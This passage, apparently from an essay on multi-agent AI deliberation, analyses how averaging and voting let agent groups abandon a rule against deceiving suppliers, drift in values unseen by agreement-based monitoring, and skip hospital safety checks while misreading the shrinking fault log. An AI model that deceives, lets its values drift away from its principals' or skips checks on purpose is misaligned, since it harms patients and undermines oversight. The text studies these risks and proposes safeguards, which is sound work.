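Suppose nine agents hold that they should never deceive a supplier, and a tenth would deceive whenever it helps. On a scale of willingness to deceive, the nine are at 0 and the tenth is at 1. With equal weights, the averaging theorem predicts a consensus of 0.1, which might mean deceiving in one suitable case out of ten. The agents may well do this. But the nine held an absolute rule, which any value above 0 breaks. The consensus is within the range of starting values and all ten agents influenced it equally, yet it gives up what nine of them believed.

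A different averaging formula gives a different answer. The weighted geometric average of nine 0s and a 1 is 0, so the group keeps the absolute rule. But if the developer measures honesty instead, the scores become nine 1s and a 0, the geometric average is still 0, and everyone ends up deceiving. Accuracy could decide between these methods if the question were factual, but for values, the choice of scale and formula is itself a value judgment.

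In their restaurant example, Martini and colleagues require that accommodating a friend not conflict with fundamental personal values. Compromising on a rule against deception would plausibly create such a conflict, so even a defender of averaging could refuse to average here.

Voting avoids the meaningless middle but can make a group's judgments inconsistent. Suppose that the agents would allow deception only if it prevents harm and no honest alternative exists. One agent thinks that only the first condition holds, another that only the second does, and a third that both do. A majority accepts each condition, yet only one agent would deceive. The group therefore deceives if it votes on the conditions, but not if it votes on the action. Estlund gives a similar example, in which a committee votes on a lecturer's teaching and research and then on whether to give her tenure. He isn't troubled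 by it, because he thinks a good procedure doesn't need to produce consistent group beliefs. But he can say this only because he has an independent idea of which decisions are good.

### A group that drifts together

A shift that all agents share doesn't slow their agreement, so the theorems predict no lasting clusters, and monitoring that looks for disagreement won't detect the shift.

When agents share a factual mistake, evidence from the world can still show that the whole group is wrong, as when an order to the "closed" supplier arrives on time. If the agents' values drift, whether the developer can detect it depends on the standard used to check them. Comparing the agents with a fixed record of their starting values or asking the hospital's staff can reveal the drift, but checking whether the agents agree with each other cannot. If asked only what the team's norms are, the agents would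 all answer correctly, because the norms had changed along with their values.

### A lone agent that is right

Suppose nine agents now favour skipping the check and one objects. The theorems predict the same outcome for the objector as for a lone agent with a bad idea. Trimming discards its view, and averaging brings the others to that view if the objector never changes its mind.

A vote count can't show whether the agents are more often right or wrong. Goodin and Estlund (2004) observe that, in a large group, a vote of 60 to 40 per cent implies that the average voter is right either 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. If each of the ten agents is independently right 60 per cent of the time, a nine-to-one majority is right with a probability of 96 per cent. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the probability is 4 per cent. A developer who is 80 per cent sure that the agents are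 right 60 per cent of the time, rather than 40, should be 78 per cent confident in the majority's answer. More agents voting the same way could never raise that confidence above 80 per cent.

The developer can raise that 80 per cent by testing the agents on questions of fact, and can still examine the lone agent's objection on questions of values. If that agent points to a sentence in the hospital's policy or a patient whom the others overlooked, the developer can check this reason even when there is no way to check the conclusion. A team that exchanges only votes or scores would lose the reason.

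### Values that decide what counts as evidence

Disagreements often mix facts and values. Suppose that one glove order in 200 is faulty and that each check costs £2 of staff time. One agent values the harm from a faulty order at £200, so it expects a check to prevent £1 of harm and skips it. Another values the harm at £2,000, so it expects a check to prevent £10 of harm and does it. The two agree on every fact, so more evidence and better networks would not resolve their disagreement. If they also disagreed about the fault rate, the results about truth would apply to that part of the dispute. Martini and colleagues recommend separating the factual and value parts where possible but admit that this is generally difficult.

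Learning the truth is especially difficult when the agents' priorities decide which facts they collect. A team that checks all 1,000 orders finds about five faulty ones. If it comes to care less about safety and skips the check on 800 small orders, it finds about one, and the other four reach the wards. An agent that reads the log without noticing the change will conclude that faults have become five times rarer, which seems to justify skipping more checks.

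This resembles how agents in Zollman's model stop testing an option they have abandoned. Zollman's agents want to know which option is better and are misled by unlucky results, whereas here a change in values reduces the evidence against that change. The results on search still predict that a false belief will last as long as nobody tests it. More communication won't correct it, because every agent reads the same log. Random checks that no agent can cancel would keep evidence coming in whatever the team's priorities.

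### What experiments on contested topics can show

Questions about euthanasia or electric-car subsidies have no answer key, so researchers compare groups that talk with agents that answer alone, as in the experiment with songs. This comparison can show that talking changed the answers. If several groups with the same starting conditions reach different answers, it can also show that the outcome depends on chance or on who spoke first.

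The researchers need to know how much answers vary without contact. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages of two separate groups of ten will typically differ by about 0.09 even without discussion. The average over many groups can also hide an effect. If the independent average is 0.7 and discussion leads half the groups to 0.9 and half to 0.5, the overall average is still 0.7, even though each group's outcome now depends on chance.

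The comparison can't show whether the change was for the worse. Suppose the hospital wants its agents to rate the importance of the check at 0.9, and they answer 0.7 when asked alone. One discussion takes them to 0.8 and another to 0.6. Both discussions shift the answer by 0.1, but only the first brings it closer to what the hospital wants. Independent answers also carry the bias that all the copies share, so a group that stays close to them may be reproducing that bias.

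Independent judgment is a better benchmark for some purposes than for others. To find out whether a few early or insistent agents decide for everyone, researchers can directly measure how far the group's answers move from those the agents gave independently. To find out whether agents will act against their principals' wishes, researchers can state those wishes in advance, withhold them from some of the agents, and see whether discussion spreads or erodes them. Asking each agent again in private, without the discussion in its context, would help distinguish a lasting priority from one the agent expressed only while it could see the others' messages.
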